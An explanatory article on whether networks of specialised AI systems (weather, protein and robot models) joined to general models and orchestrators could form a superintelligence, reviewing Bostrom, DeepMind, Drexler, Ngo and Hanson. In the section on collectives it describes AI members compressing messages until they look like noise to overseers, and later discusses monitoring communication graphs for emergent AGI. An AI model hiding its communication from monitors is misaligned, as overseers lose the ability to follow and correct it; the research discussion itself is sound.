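# Whether specialised AI in physical sectors and general reasoning systems could together form a superintelligence

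## Specialised systems, general models and agents

A superintelligence is, loosely, an AI system that outperforms people across a very broad range of tasks. Many people picture it as one very capable model, or many copies of one. Some forecasters expect it to come instead from many separate systems that call on one another. For physical work, this would mean connecting robot controllers, weather models, protein models and automated laboratories to general models that reason, write and plan. Most of these parts already exist, and engineers have begun to connect them. Whether the result could be a superintelligence depends on what each part does and what passes between them.

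### Specialised systems

A specialised system, or specialist, is an AI system built or trained for one domain. The specialists most relevant here are those in physical sectors, which are areas of work whose results depend on matter and machines, such as manufacturing, transport, energy, farming and laboratory science.

Weather forecasting has a mature example. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that serves 35 countries, runs a model named AIFS. Its input is a description of the atmosphere (temperature, humidity, wind and so on at 13 pressure levels, plus surface quantities such as soil moisture) on a grid with points about 28 km apart. The model takes two of these snapshots, one for now and one for six hours ago, and outputs a snapshot for six hours ahead:

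$$\hat{x}_{t+6} = f(x_t,\ x_{t-6})$$

The model then takes its output as its next input. Forty rounds make a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor, according to *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026). ECMWF trained that version on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned it on ECMWF's own records from 2016 to 2022. During fine-tuning, the model had to forecast from its own predictions up to three days ahead.

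AIFS learns statistical patterns from past weather instead of solving physical equations as ECMWF's older system does, so its forecasts can sometimes be physically impossible. A previous version produced negative rainfall. Moldovan and colleagues fixed this by adding a final layer that sets negative values to zero, and forecasts of light rain also improved. AIFS also depends on other systems for its starting snapshot of the weather, which is the same one the physics-based system uses. The snapshot combines an earlier short forecast with around 60 million observations from satellites, planes, boats and buoys (ECMWF, 2025). With this snapshot, AIFS beats physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, using roughly a thousandth of the energy per forecast. A second version, live since May 2026, added waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026).

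The second example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. It takes in the sequences of one or more proteins or strands of DNA and RNA, along with text codes for small molecules such as drugs. It outputs a position for every atom in the combined structure and an estimate of how wrong each part is likely to be. The training data came mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have measured. During training, the network received atom positions with random noise added and had to recover the true ones. When making a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

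This method tends to produce plausible but false structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model to the training data, because that model represented such stretches as loose loops.

AlphaFold 3 is no longer the leading system in its field. The research institute Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which builds on a model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences and predicts more accurately how antibodies attach to their targets. By August 2026 Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had "largely accomplished the task it was built to solve". That description would hardly fit a general model, which has no single task to accomplish.

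The third example acts on the world as well as predicting it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot controller that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the usual form as a policy

$$\pi(A_t \mid I_t,\ \ell_t,\ q_t)$$

where $I_t$ stands for the current camera images, $\ell_t$ for the instruction in ordinary language ("put the cup on the shelf"), and $q_t$ for the robot's own state, such as the angles of its joints. The output $A_t$ is a short run of future movements. Developers prefer a run to a single movement partly because the model may compute only a few times a second, while a robot needs commands tens of times a second to move smoothly.

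Developers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text from the web, and training it further on robot data. For the model π0, this data came to about 10,000 hours of recordings, made while people steered robots by remote control. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA, which is the same kind of model.

A single robot can already combine several models, and a VLA is often only one layer of it. *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Candelon and Asséo, 2026) describes three layers in a system from Figure, a Californian robotics company: one for balance, one that turns perception into actions such as grasping, and one that plans when the situation is unfamiliar. Figure says a small learned model now handles balance, replacing 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

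Specialisation is a matter of degree. AlphaFold 3 outperformed a set of tools that each handled one kind of molecular interaction, and it looks general beside them. A vision-language-action (VLA) model learns much of what it knows about objects and words from web data unrelated to robots. A useful way to judge how specialised a system is is by the inputs it accepts and the outputs it produces. For example, a user cannot ask the weather model AIFS about a protein, because it has no input for the question.

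### General models

A general model is a large model, trained on broad data such as text, code and images, that can reason, write, program and use software across many subjects. Developers typically train it first to predict its data and then refine it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as writing code that passes tests.

By December 2026, such models match or exceed experts in much of what a person can do at a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the post that launched one of them, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, it scored 72.6%, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

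The model's performance is uneven, though. It scored 64.6% on a benchmark of scientific work done through a computer's command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the tests of professional work. OpenAI describes its role in science as working inside specialised software, inspecting data and helping researchers decide what to investigate next. The model depends on someone or something else to take new measurements.

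General models have also started to control robots. In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) showed Google's general model Gemini 4 Argon controlling a four-legged robot with an arm. The task was to step on the pedal of a bin and throw away drink cans, and the model first built a simulated copy of the bin to practise on. Kadam and Parsa note that a VLA outputs movements directly, whereas these general models plan the task and then write and run control code. People who expect general models to take over the work of specialised systems will cite demonstrations like this one.

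### Tool calls, agents and orchestrators

A general model on its own only turns input into output. Tool calls connect it to other systems. Developers add a short description of a tool to the model's input, giving its name, what it does and what information it needs. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, a surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. The tool can be a calculator, a database, a weather model or the switch on a furnace. In each case, the model outputs a request as text and receives a result, usually as text or an image.

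An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions and reading their results. In practice, it is often a general model that calls tools in a loop until it meets the goal or runs out of budget.

*From question to forecast* (Modigliani, Pidduck and Quintino, 2026) describes a test in which ECMWF staff asked an agent to plot the temperature over Italy for the next seven days, without telling it where to find the data. They repeated the task ten times across seven forecast datasets from six providers, and logged each point at which the agent stalled, failed or needed a workaround. Of the 27 problems they logged, 19 concerned software and documentation. The agent spent far longer looking for the right program and web page than working on the data, and at one provider it couldn't get past the login. The general model handled the meteorology easily but lacked the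 local knowledge of how to request the data. ECMWF's remedy is a "skill", a small package of instructions, notes and scripts written by people who know the service.

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, gives the parts to other systems and combines the results. Google sells a similar but simpler system called Orchestrator. According to *Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen Turns Model Choice Into a Routing Decision* (Smith, 2026), it passes programming tasks between faster models and more powerful reasoning models. This saves money and time, but the models are all of broadly the same kind. An orchestrator for physical work has to work with systems that share almost nothing with it, such as a VLA or a materials model.

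### One task through all the parts

An invented example shows how specialised systems, general models and agents can work together. A gas turbine maker wants a ceramic coating that will protect metal blades for 500 hours at 1,400 °C. Its current coating flakes off at 1,250 °C. An engineer gives the problem to a general model that acts as orchestrator.

The general model searches the published literature and draws up 3,000 candidate compositions. It then makes a tool call to a specialised materials model, trained on the known properties of many compounds. It sends the composition and crystal structure of each candidate, and the materials model returns predictions of its melting point, heat conductivity and expansion when hot. Expansion matters because a coating that expands more or less than the metal underneath will crack away from it. The materials model has no representation of a turbine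 blade, so the general model has to take this into account. It drops every candidate that needs scarce elements or whose expansion is a poor match for the metal, and keeps eight.

Next it writes a procedure for a laboratory robot to follow for each candidate: mix powders in set proportions, coat a metal disc, heat it, and photograph and weigh it at intervals. A VLA controls the robot's arm. It takes in the instruction "put the coated disc in the left-hand furnace" with the camera images and joint angles, and outputs movements. A tool call sets the furnace's temperature, so the furnace itself needs no AI.

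Suppose the measurements then show that the candidate with the best predictions flakes after 60 hours, while one from the middle of the list lasts 400. The general model compares these results with the predictions and proposes an explanation, perhaps that long heating changed the crystal structure and therefore how much the material expands. It orders a microscope image to check this and sends out a revised batch.

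Digital reasoning determined which properties mattered, what to try first and what to infer from a failure. Without it, even a good materials model and a good robot would have no experiment to run.

The parts communicated the rest through language, if "language" includes numbers and file formats as well as sentences. This limited how much information they could share. The materials model computed a great deal about each compound but passed on only three numbers. If one of them had been the uncertainty of its prediction, the general model might have ranked the candidates differently.

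Physical tests with the robot, the furnace and the scales overturned the ranking. Real cases suggest that this is not peculiar to the example. When Biohub used ESMFold2 to design proteins that should attach to five medical targets, laboratory tests confirmed between 36% and 88% of the compact designs, but only 15% to 29% of those based on antibodies. These rates are impressive for a search that took days, but most of the antibody-based designs did not bind, and finding out which ones required laboratory tests.

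### Two claims to keep apart

The coating example involves no superhuman ability, since a competent materials laboratory does the same work, more slowly. According to the network argument, which starts from arrangements like this one, specialists and general models could together form a superintelligence if enough of them, of enough different kinds, communicated.

The argument that a large enough network of systems would eventually reach superintelligence often comes with a forecast that a network will get there before a single model does, or instead of it. Anyone who makes this forecast must accept the argument, but someone can accept the argument and still expect one general model, or copies of it, to reach superintelligence first and make most specialised systems unnecessary.

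The two claims need different evidence. In the coating example, the network argument needs evidence that the joined system finds materials that the general model, the materials model and a good human laboratory would each have missed, and that the same happens across a very wide range of other work. The forecast depends on how soon general models can do the specialists' work. If they learn to predict the properties of materials as well as the materials model does, and to control the arm with their own code, those two tasks will no longer need separate specialists. The furnace and the scales would remain, but they are instruments, so the system would be a single model using instruments rather than a network of AI systems.

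## When a network of systems counts as superintelligent

Defining a superintelligence as a system that outperforms people across a very broad range of tasks leaves open which people it has to outperform and whether a group of systems can qualify. Researchers have answered these questions differently, so a network can meet one definition but not another.

### How high the definitions set the bar

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, and said that it could be "an ensemble of networked computers". He excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do tasks that no individual could, because he did not regard them as intellects and because they do badly at some things any person does easily, such as holding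 a conversation. The objection about conversation hardly applies to a network of AI systems, since a user can talk to the orchestrator while hundreds of other systems work in the background. It is harder to settle whether such a network is an intellect.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain people care about, and described three forms it could take. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) quote his wording in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform "any current cognitive system" across many broad fields.

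Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence is much harder to meet than his general one, because the current cognitive systems a network must outperform include companies, universities and whole scientific fields. As *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes, his comparison extends to the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. A network that could match a first-rate team of fifty researchers in any field would easily outperform every individual person, so it would seem to meet the general definition, but it would fall far short of collective superintelligence.

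Each form suits different work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. Collectives do best when a task divides into parts that can proceed in parallel. Bostrom also thinks each form could eventually produce the others. This complicates forecasts about networks, because a network might reach superintelligence by designing a single model that has it.

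In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give a more concrete bar, defining artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Their example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology so that the experts can't build a superintelligence and give it the problem. They set the bar this high partly to avoid drawing a line between individuals and collectives, and they accept that one ASI might consist of millions of instances. They also suggest that a system meeting a lower threshold, expert level across a broad set of tasks, is arguably a form of superintelligence.

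For a more formal footing they turn to a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the co-authors, published in 2007. It scores an agent $\pi$ by its results on every task that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the agent can expect on task $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks carry more weight. Nobody can compute the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide. The formula depends only on the agent's behaviour, so a network and a single model that behaved identically would get the same score.

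A high average can hide large gaps in ability. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) used average performance over all possible problems to argue that the AI of its day was already smarter than any human, because computers can run many algorithms that people can't. The requirement that a superintelligence outperform humans on virtually all tasks people care about rules out this argument.

How much robots matter depends on whether superintelligence is defined only by cognitive ability. If a superintelligence only has to think better than people, a general model could qualify without doing physical work, and specialised systems in physical sectors would be optional. Genewein and colleagues refer to all domains of human activity, which seems to include plumbing and surgery, though they set aside forecasts about robotics. On this wider reading, a system has to get physical work done, either through specialised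 systems or by controlling the machines itself.

### Superhuman in one field

AlphaFold 3 predicts protein structures far better than any person could, but it can do almost nothing else. Some researchers call a system like this a domain-specific superintelligence. *AI as IA* (2025) traces the idea to Bostrom and applies it to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and to AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" instead, and applies it even to a pocket calculator. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude AlphaFold from artificial superintelligence (ASI).

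*Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025) also uses the term for a language model with deep training in one field, based on a structured database of the field's concepts and their relationships. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) applies it to a whole network of models. For example, a small orchestrator takes a question about a supply chain disruption, sends the part about storms to a model specialised in weather, and combines the replies it gets from the network. The case for this design is that small specialised models save energy, money and time. The network could deliver all of these savings without outperforming a large organisation at anything.

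### Collections of abilities and joint abilities

It might seem that a network could become superintelligent just by collecting enough savants. Suppose it has a superhuman specialist for every field, and a router that sends each task to the right one. If the router makes no mistakes, the network does exactly as well on a task $t$ as its best member:

$$P(t) = \max_i\ p_i(t)$$

where $p_i(t)$ is how well member $i$ does alone. This is a collection of abilities. A network has a joint ability when $P(t) > \max_i p_i(t)$, because the task needs several members at once. The search for a turbine coating is meant to work this way: the materials model could not plan an experiment, and the general model needed its predictions.

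*Human ≠ AGI* argues that one agent with all these separate abilities would on average outperform any person, since each person learns only a few domains, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. But many problems need knowledge from more than one field. A hundred fields make 4,950 pairs, and a router with one specialist per field has no specialist for a problem that needs two fields together. Large organisations are good at combining fields, so a network that only routes tasks would probably fail Genewein and colleagues' test, however good its members were.

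Systems can fail at a task alone and succeed together simply because each has a different tool. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues for the patchwork AGI hypothesis, that general ability first appears in a group of agents none of which has it alone. It gives the example of a financial report: one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, another analyses them in code, and an orchestrator writes the summary. None of these agents could produce the report alone, but only because each lacks the others' tools. A general model with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter can write the whole report. A claim of joint ability should therefore specify what each member had access to when it failed alone.

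### Group agents

Both DeepMind papers draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose *Group Agency* (2011) examines when a group is an agent in its own right. On their account, an agent has representational states (roughly, beliefs), motivational states (roughly, goals) and the capacity to act on both. A group can have all three, and its beliefs and goals can differ from those of its members.

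A voting puzzle that List and Pettit discuss shows how. Suppose three AI inspectors must decide whether to approve a coating, and the rule is to approve it only if it stays attached and keeps the metal cool.

| | Stays attached? | Keeps the metal cool? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector A | yes | yes | yes |
| Inspector B | yes | no | no |
| Inspector C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

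The majority view is inconsistent even though each inspector's view is consistent, because the majority accepts both conditions but rejects what follows from them. A group that voted on everything could end up with no coherent position to act on. One remedy is to vote only on the conditions and derive the decision from those results. The group then approves the coating, although two of its three members would have rejected it. The approval comes from how the group is organised, and nobody could predict it by polling the members on whether to approve.

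Group agency doesn't require much intelligence, and a parish council may well have it. A system can also score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure without it. Group agency matters mainly to Bostrom's exclusion of companies, because a group with stable beliefs and goals has a better claim to be an intellect than a crowd does. It also helps a network on a long project, whose members need to act on one consistent account of what they have found.

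### Six hard cases

A system counts as a network here only if its members are themselves intelligent to some degree. *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021) requires the components of a collective intelligence to have some agency, intelligence or ability to react to their environment, and requires this to be central to the intelligence of the whole. Without this condition, any computer would qualify, since it contains billions of transistors. The network is also one system if it is organised so that it can take on a task as a whole and return a result.

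A corporation's members are people, and its procedures for reaching and carrying out decisions make it a good candidate for a group agent, but it falls well short of superintelligence. As AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* points out, a corporation can design every part of a smartphone because the work can be divided into tasks that individual people can do, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity either. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, large corporations are roughly the benchmark a superintelligence has to exceed.

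A market is a network but usually not a single system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI agents trading with one another could develop abilities beyond those of any participant, because prices combine what many traders know. But a market has no goals of its own, and nobody can give it a task. A buyer can pay participants to do a task, but then the buyer's agent is acting as an orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI in such an economy as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. That idea is coherent, but it makes the market hard to compare with a team of experts, because the market as a whole doesn't produce an answer.

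A thousand copies of one general model become a network when they exchange messages, and one system when they also divide up a shared task. Without messages they are a thousand separate attempts, which can still be very useful. If each copy has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem and the chances are independent, at least one copy succeeds with probability $1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 0.993$. In practice, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and something has to pick out the right answer. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much identical models gain from working together, but they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level copies, each running much faster than today's models, would amount to an ASI. An ASI of this kind would support the single-model view, because it would contain no specialists.

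One model with many tools is one system, and whether it is also a network depends on the tools. How the tools are connected doesn't settle this, because a model calls a furnace in much the same way as it calls a weather model. A furnace only holds the temperature it is set to, so calling one does not create a network. The weather model AIFS has learned patterns from decades of weather data that a general model has not. A good forecast depends on those patterns, so a general model calling AIFS is a small network. A hand-written physics simulator falls somewhere in between. Genewein and colleagues discuss calls to simulators and code interpreters as a way to improve individual models, separately from their discussion of groups of agents. People forecasting superintelligence would therefore disagree about whether some systems are networks or single models performing well.

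A mixture-of-experts model sounds like a team but is one system and not a network. In some layers of the model, a small routing component sends each fragment of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and adds up their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{chosen}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $x$ is the model's internal representation of the fragment, $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ is the weight on its output. Developers normally train the router and the experts together on one objective. An expert receives and produces only lists of numbers from the middle of the model, so nobody could give it a task of its own. The purpose is to run a very large model at a manageable cost.

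The last case is a network that hires people for its physical tasks. It is one system if the AI agents coordinate the work, but it is only partly artificial because some of its members are people. Tomašev and colleagues accept it as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense", provided that the AI agents alone set the objectives and that people do only narrow expert tasks or physical ones. If people could contribute anything they liked, the label would mean very little. In the coating example, a technician could replace the robot arm and its VLA, which would remove much of the need for robot specialists, at least when speed didn't matter. But it would be hard to finish in a tenth of the time, as Genewein and colleagues require, if manual work by people took up most of that time.

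### A collective and a single system with equal output

Two systems that do the same amount of intellectual work can differ in how easy they are to understand, change and control. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, compares a single AGI with a collective of fairly similar, generally intelligent AIs whose combined output is the same. He distinguishes this collective from a model whose modules are trained together, and from the interlinked, task-specific AI services that Eric Drexler has proposed.

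Ngo expects a collective to be easier to interpret than a single system, because its members need a standardised language to pass information, while a single system's modules may develop private formats. People could also slow the exchange down to make it easier to follow. Donald Hobson, commenting on Ngo's post, objects that members short of bandwidth would compress their messages, and well-compressed data looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it.

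A collective can also reorganise itself more easily than a single system, whose modules are trained together and so fit together rigidly. But training them together probably also makes them work more efficiently. Ngo argues that a person with a brain twice the size would be much more intelligent than two people collaborating. A single system is also easier to retrain, because developers can train it directly on a new objective. In a collective, it is hard to tell which member deserves credit for a result. An agent that starts learning a new skill may also disrupt the others, and the resulting drop in reward then trains it to stop.

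Ngo is less sure about agency. Members with different goals may work against one another and make the collective less goal-directed, but competition between them could also push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. He does not conclude which arrangement is generally safer, and thinks the answer depends mainly on how developers train the individual members.

A network of specialists and general models is closer to Drexler's services than to the collective in *AGIs as collectives*, because a weather model can't replace a robot controller. Ngo's point about efficiency still applies. Developers could make a general model and a materials model work together better by training them as a unit, but the more they did so, the more the result would be a single system with modules rather than a network.

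Hobson doubts that there is a sharp line between one AI and many. One test he offers is to imagine cutting the cables between two sets of computers and ask whether both sides would still pursue goals. In the coating example, the general model would keep looking for a coating and the materials model would sit idle. By this test they are not two agents, although they meet the looser condition in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*.

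### Recognising a patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues warn that people may not immediately recognise a patchwork AGI, because it might form among agents already in use rather than in a single model that developers can test before release. They propose looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as general. They would also map which agents communicate with each other and look for stable groups that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores". Since the change may be gradual, they suggest tracking trends such as the difficulty of the hardest tasks that teams complete. These signs concern human-level generality, so a network could show all of them and still be far from superintelligent.

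Showing that no member can do a task alone is laborious but feasible in a closed network. With 50 agents and 1,000 tasks, it takes 50,000 solo runs. Each agent also needs as much computing time as the whole team had, or the comparison may only show that more computing time helps. Even then, a failed run is weak evidence that an agent can't do the task, because a better prompt might have worked. Testing every possible team is infeasible, since 50 agents can form about $10^{15}$ of them, so a monitor would have to follow the teams that actually form. The results would also go out of date quickly, because some tasks stop needing a team whenever general models improve.

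Breadth is harder to pin down, because Tomašev and colleagues don't say how many domains would be enough. Benchmarks cover much of the work people do at computers, but physical work is slow to test. A single trial of the turbine coating takes 500 hours in a furnace. Superintelligence is even harder to test for, because nobody can hire tens of thousands of experts for ten years to provide a comparison. Evaluators would have to use problems that a whole field has tried and failed to solve. Mathematics has plenty of these, and AI has begun to solve them. Genewein and colleagues cite a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. But success in mathematics is weak evidence of ability in farming or manufacturing.

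The communication graph is the easiest of the signs to measure, for anyone who has the logs. In a group of $n$ agents with $m$ links between them, the density is

$$d = \frac{2m}{n(n-1)}$$

and software can search for groups that stay dense for weeks. A company could do this for its own agents today. Across companies, nobody has all the logs. Tomašev and colleagues propose markets in which every agent has a permanent identity and its actions go into a tamper-resistant record, which would supply much of the missing data.

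But even complete logs would be a poor guide to ability. A payment system and a fraud checker can exchange messages all day without achieving anything new, while the materials model in the coating search made its contribution with only three numbers per candidate. At best, a monitor can use the logs to find clusters of agents that exchange many messages and put those agents through the solo tests first.

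## The argument for superintelligence from a network of specialists

Companies and scientific fields outperform every individual person by dividing work among specialists. According to the network argument, AI systems could do the same on a larger scale, because developers can copy them at will and they exchange messages much faster than people do. Several writers have defended parts of the argument, though seldom with physical work in mind. In its strongest form it has five premises:

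1. In physical sectors, specialists stay better or cheaper than general models at many tasks.
2. General models can draw on the specialists' competence through an interface, such as a tool call.
3. Agents can find one another and divide work at low cost.
4. Joined systems can do things that none of their members can do alone.
5. The network becomes broad enough, and improves fast enough, to outperform large human organisations.

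In the search for a turbine coating, the materials model predicts how much each compound expands, and the general model gets that number through a tool call. If the general model could also find an airline's model of engine wear and a supplier's model of powder prices, without an engineer to connect them, it might choose a coating that wears out slightly sooner but costs far less over the engine's life, a choice neither the airline nor the supplier could have worked out alone.

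The last premise extends this to thousands of specialists. When a network that covers 100 fields adds one more field, it gains 100 new pairs of fields. Most pairs are probably useless, since few problems need both a protein model and a model of road traffic, but the argument requires only that enough of them are useful.

### Which claim needs which premise

The claim that a network *could* become superintelligent needs much less than the forecast that a network will get there *first*.

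| Premise | Needed for "could" | Needed for "first" |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists stay better or cheaper | Only that they add something the general model lacks | Yes, until the network passes the bar |
| An interface gives access to their competence | Yes | Yes |
| Finding and coordinating agents is cheap | No | Yes |
| Joined systems can do what no member can | Yes | Yes |
| The network grows broad and improves fast | Breadth, at any speed | Both, well before a single model gets there |

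Engineers could in principle connect ten thousand specialist systems by hand, at enormous expense, so high coordination costs don't refute the weaker claim that a network could form a superintelligence. They do cast doubt on the forecast that one will, because another approach would probably get there before a slow and expensive network.

The forecast also needs careful wording. Let $T_N$ be the date when the network becomes superintelligent, and $T_S$ the date when the best general model does so alone, using only instruments such as furnaces and scales. If the network includes that model, its orchestrator can always leave the specialists idle. Ignoring the cost of coordination, this means that

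$$T_N \le T_S$$

is true almost by definition. The forecast is interesting only if the gap between the two dates is long and the specialists do necessary work during it. A gap of ten years would matter a great deal, and a gap of two months hardly at all.

Better general models bring both dates forward, because they direct specialists better and also need them less. So the forecast depends on there being a long period in which general models can direct specialists but cannot replace them.

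### Drexler's services model

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, gave the fullest early version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected to picturing superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals. He expected AI to develop as a growing set of services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources. A service could still have broad knowledge. For example, a superhuman translation service might draw on history, chemistry and engineering, but only to translate.

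The set of services becomes general because it includes services that develop new ones. When a customer wants something that no existing service provides, development services interpret the request, propose a design, build and test a system, and monitor it in use. Drexler calls the whole set "comprehensive AI services", where "comprehensive" means much the same as "general" in AGI. AI research is also a collection of tasks, so services could gradually automate it. AI would then help to improve AI without any one system rewriting itself.

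This model supports a version of the forecast, since Drexler expected superintelligent services to come before AGI agents. He thought services would grow out of ordinary research and development, while self-improving agents would require conceptual breakthroughs. He argued that once such services were available, there would be little practical reason to build the agents. He still thought people would probably build them unless someone actively prevented it, and he saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

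### Whether an integrated agent would win

Critics replied that an integrated agent would outcompete a collection of services. The writer Gwern Branwen had already made a similar case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. It can also learn which data to collect and which computations are worth the time, so Branwen expected agents to beat passive tools even at the tasks the tools were designed for.

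Ngo gave a more detailed reply in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), arguing that many complex tasks don't divide cleanly. To write about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it often and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that wrote the essay. Ngo objected to requiring that people understand what each module does and how it connects to the others, not to modules themselves. Developers were already getting better results by training systems end to end, with all parts trained together on the final result.

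He also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services needed those faculties, it would be more efficient to build them once, in one system. If that system could also pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, it would be an AGI.

Ngo did think that services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed. This could happen, for example, if AI mastered tasks with plenty of training data without learning to reason in general. General models have since learned to reason across many subjects, so this is no longer a good reason to expect specialised services to come first in desk work, though it may still apply to work where the data has to come from machines.

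Drexler answered that integration hides complexity without removing it. An agent that could do everything would need to contain the equivalent of all the services and of whatever coordinates them. If some mechanism lets the parts of one agent work together, developers can presumably use it to connect separate services too. He accepted that end-to-end training is powerful but thought it suited one well-defined task at a time. Broad ability involves many tasks, each with its own measure of success, so he expected developers to build it by combining focused skills.

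Part of this answer has held up poorly. Training one large model on broad data produced translation, programming and legal analysis together, so nobody had to work out how to integrate them. Drexler conceded in 2023 that language models significantly weaken his argument from complexity, though he didn't think they settle the matter. In his 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he admits he had no idea how strong and general these models would become, but maintains that the broader picture is intact.

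Drexler has also argued that many skills have little to do with one another. There are few direct links between organic synthesis and ancient Greek, for example, so keeping them in separate systems should sacrifice little. But this creates a difficulty for the network argument, because joining the systems gains little if useful links between fields are rare. If the links are common and intricate, joining the systems gains a lot, but a single model trained on everything could probably make better use of them.

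The network argument is strongest where the links are valuable but simple enough to pass through an interface. The coating search fits this description, since the general model needs only three numbers about each compound. Physical work might often be similar, because machines and materials already have fairly clear boundaries. For example, a furnace needs a temperature setting, whatever the reason for choosing it. Controlling a robot's hand is less promising, because what the hand should do next depends on what the cameras and joints register from moment to moment.

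### Why one system might not pull ahead

Even if integrated systems are more efficient, one of them would have to get far ahead to make the network irrelevant. The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that this will happen. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of the scenario he finds implausible, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big innovation in its AI system's architecture. The improved system quickly helps the team find more, until it outperforms everyone else.

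In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, Hanson tells the same story about cities. Making one part of a city more efficient attracts people, which increases the gains from improving the other parts. In this story, a team with a deep enough theory of cities could design a super-city, charge trillions for the right to live there, spend the money on better theories and eventually conquer the world. Nobody worries about this because nobody expects to find such a theory. Cities have a vast number of interdependent parts and improve through many separate changes, and Hanson thinks the same is true of minds.

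Hanson uses the term "lumpiness" for the extent to which progress depends on a few big improvements rather than a steady trickle of small ones, as Bergal (2019) explains in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*. In *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) recalls that Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to dominate each industry, and the monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything. He finds Drexler's case somewhat similar to his own, though Drexler argues that AI's work divides into small tasks, while Hanson argues that innovations are rarely big enough to put one project far ahead.

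Some evidence supports Hanson's view. The computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance has fallen by roughly two thirds a year. Genewein and colleagues attribute this largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's general models. But small improvements can still favour one system if a single company collects most of them and keeps them secret. Hanson also seems to have greatly underestimated the overall pace of progress, since in 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

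If Hanson is right about lumpiness, a single system is unlikely to suddenly get far ahead of all the others. That doesn't mean the leaders will be networks of specialists, because they could just as well be ten rival general models at about the same level.

### The economic case for many specialists

Tomašev and colleagues base their economic case for patchwork AGI on scarcity and dispersed knowledge. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models become much cheaper, a specialised model may still cost slightly less. This creates demand for many specialised models and for software that chooses between them.

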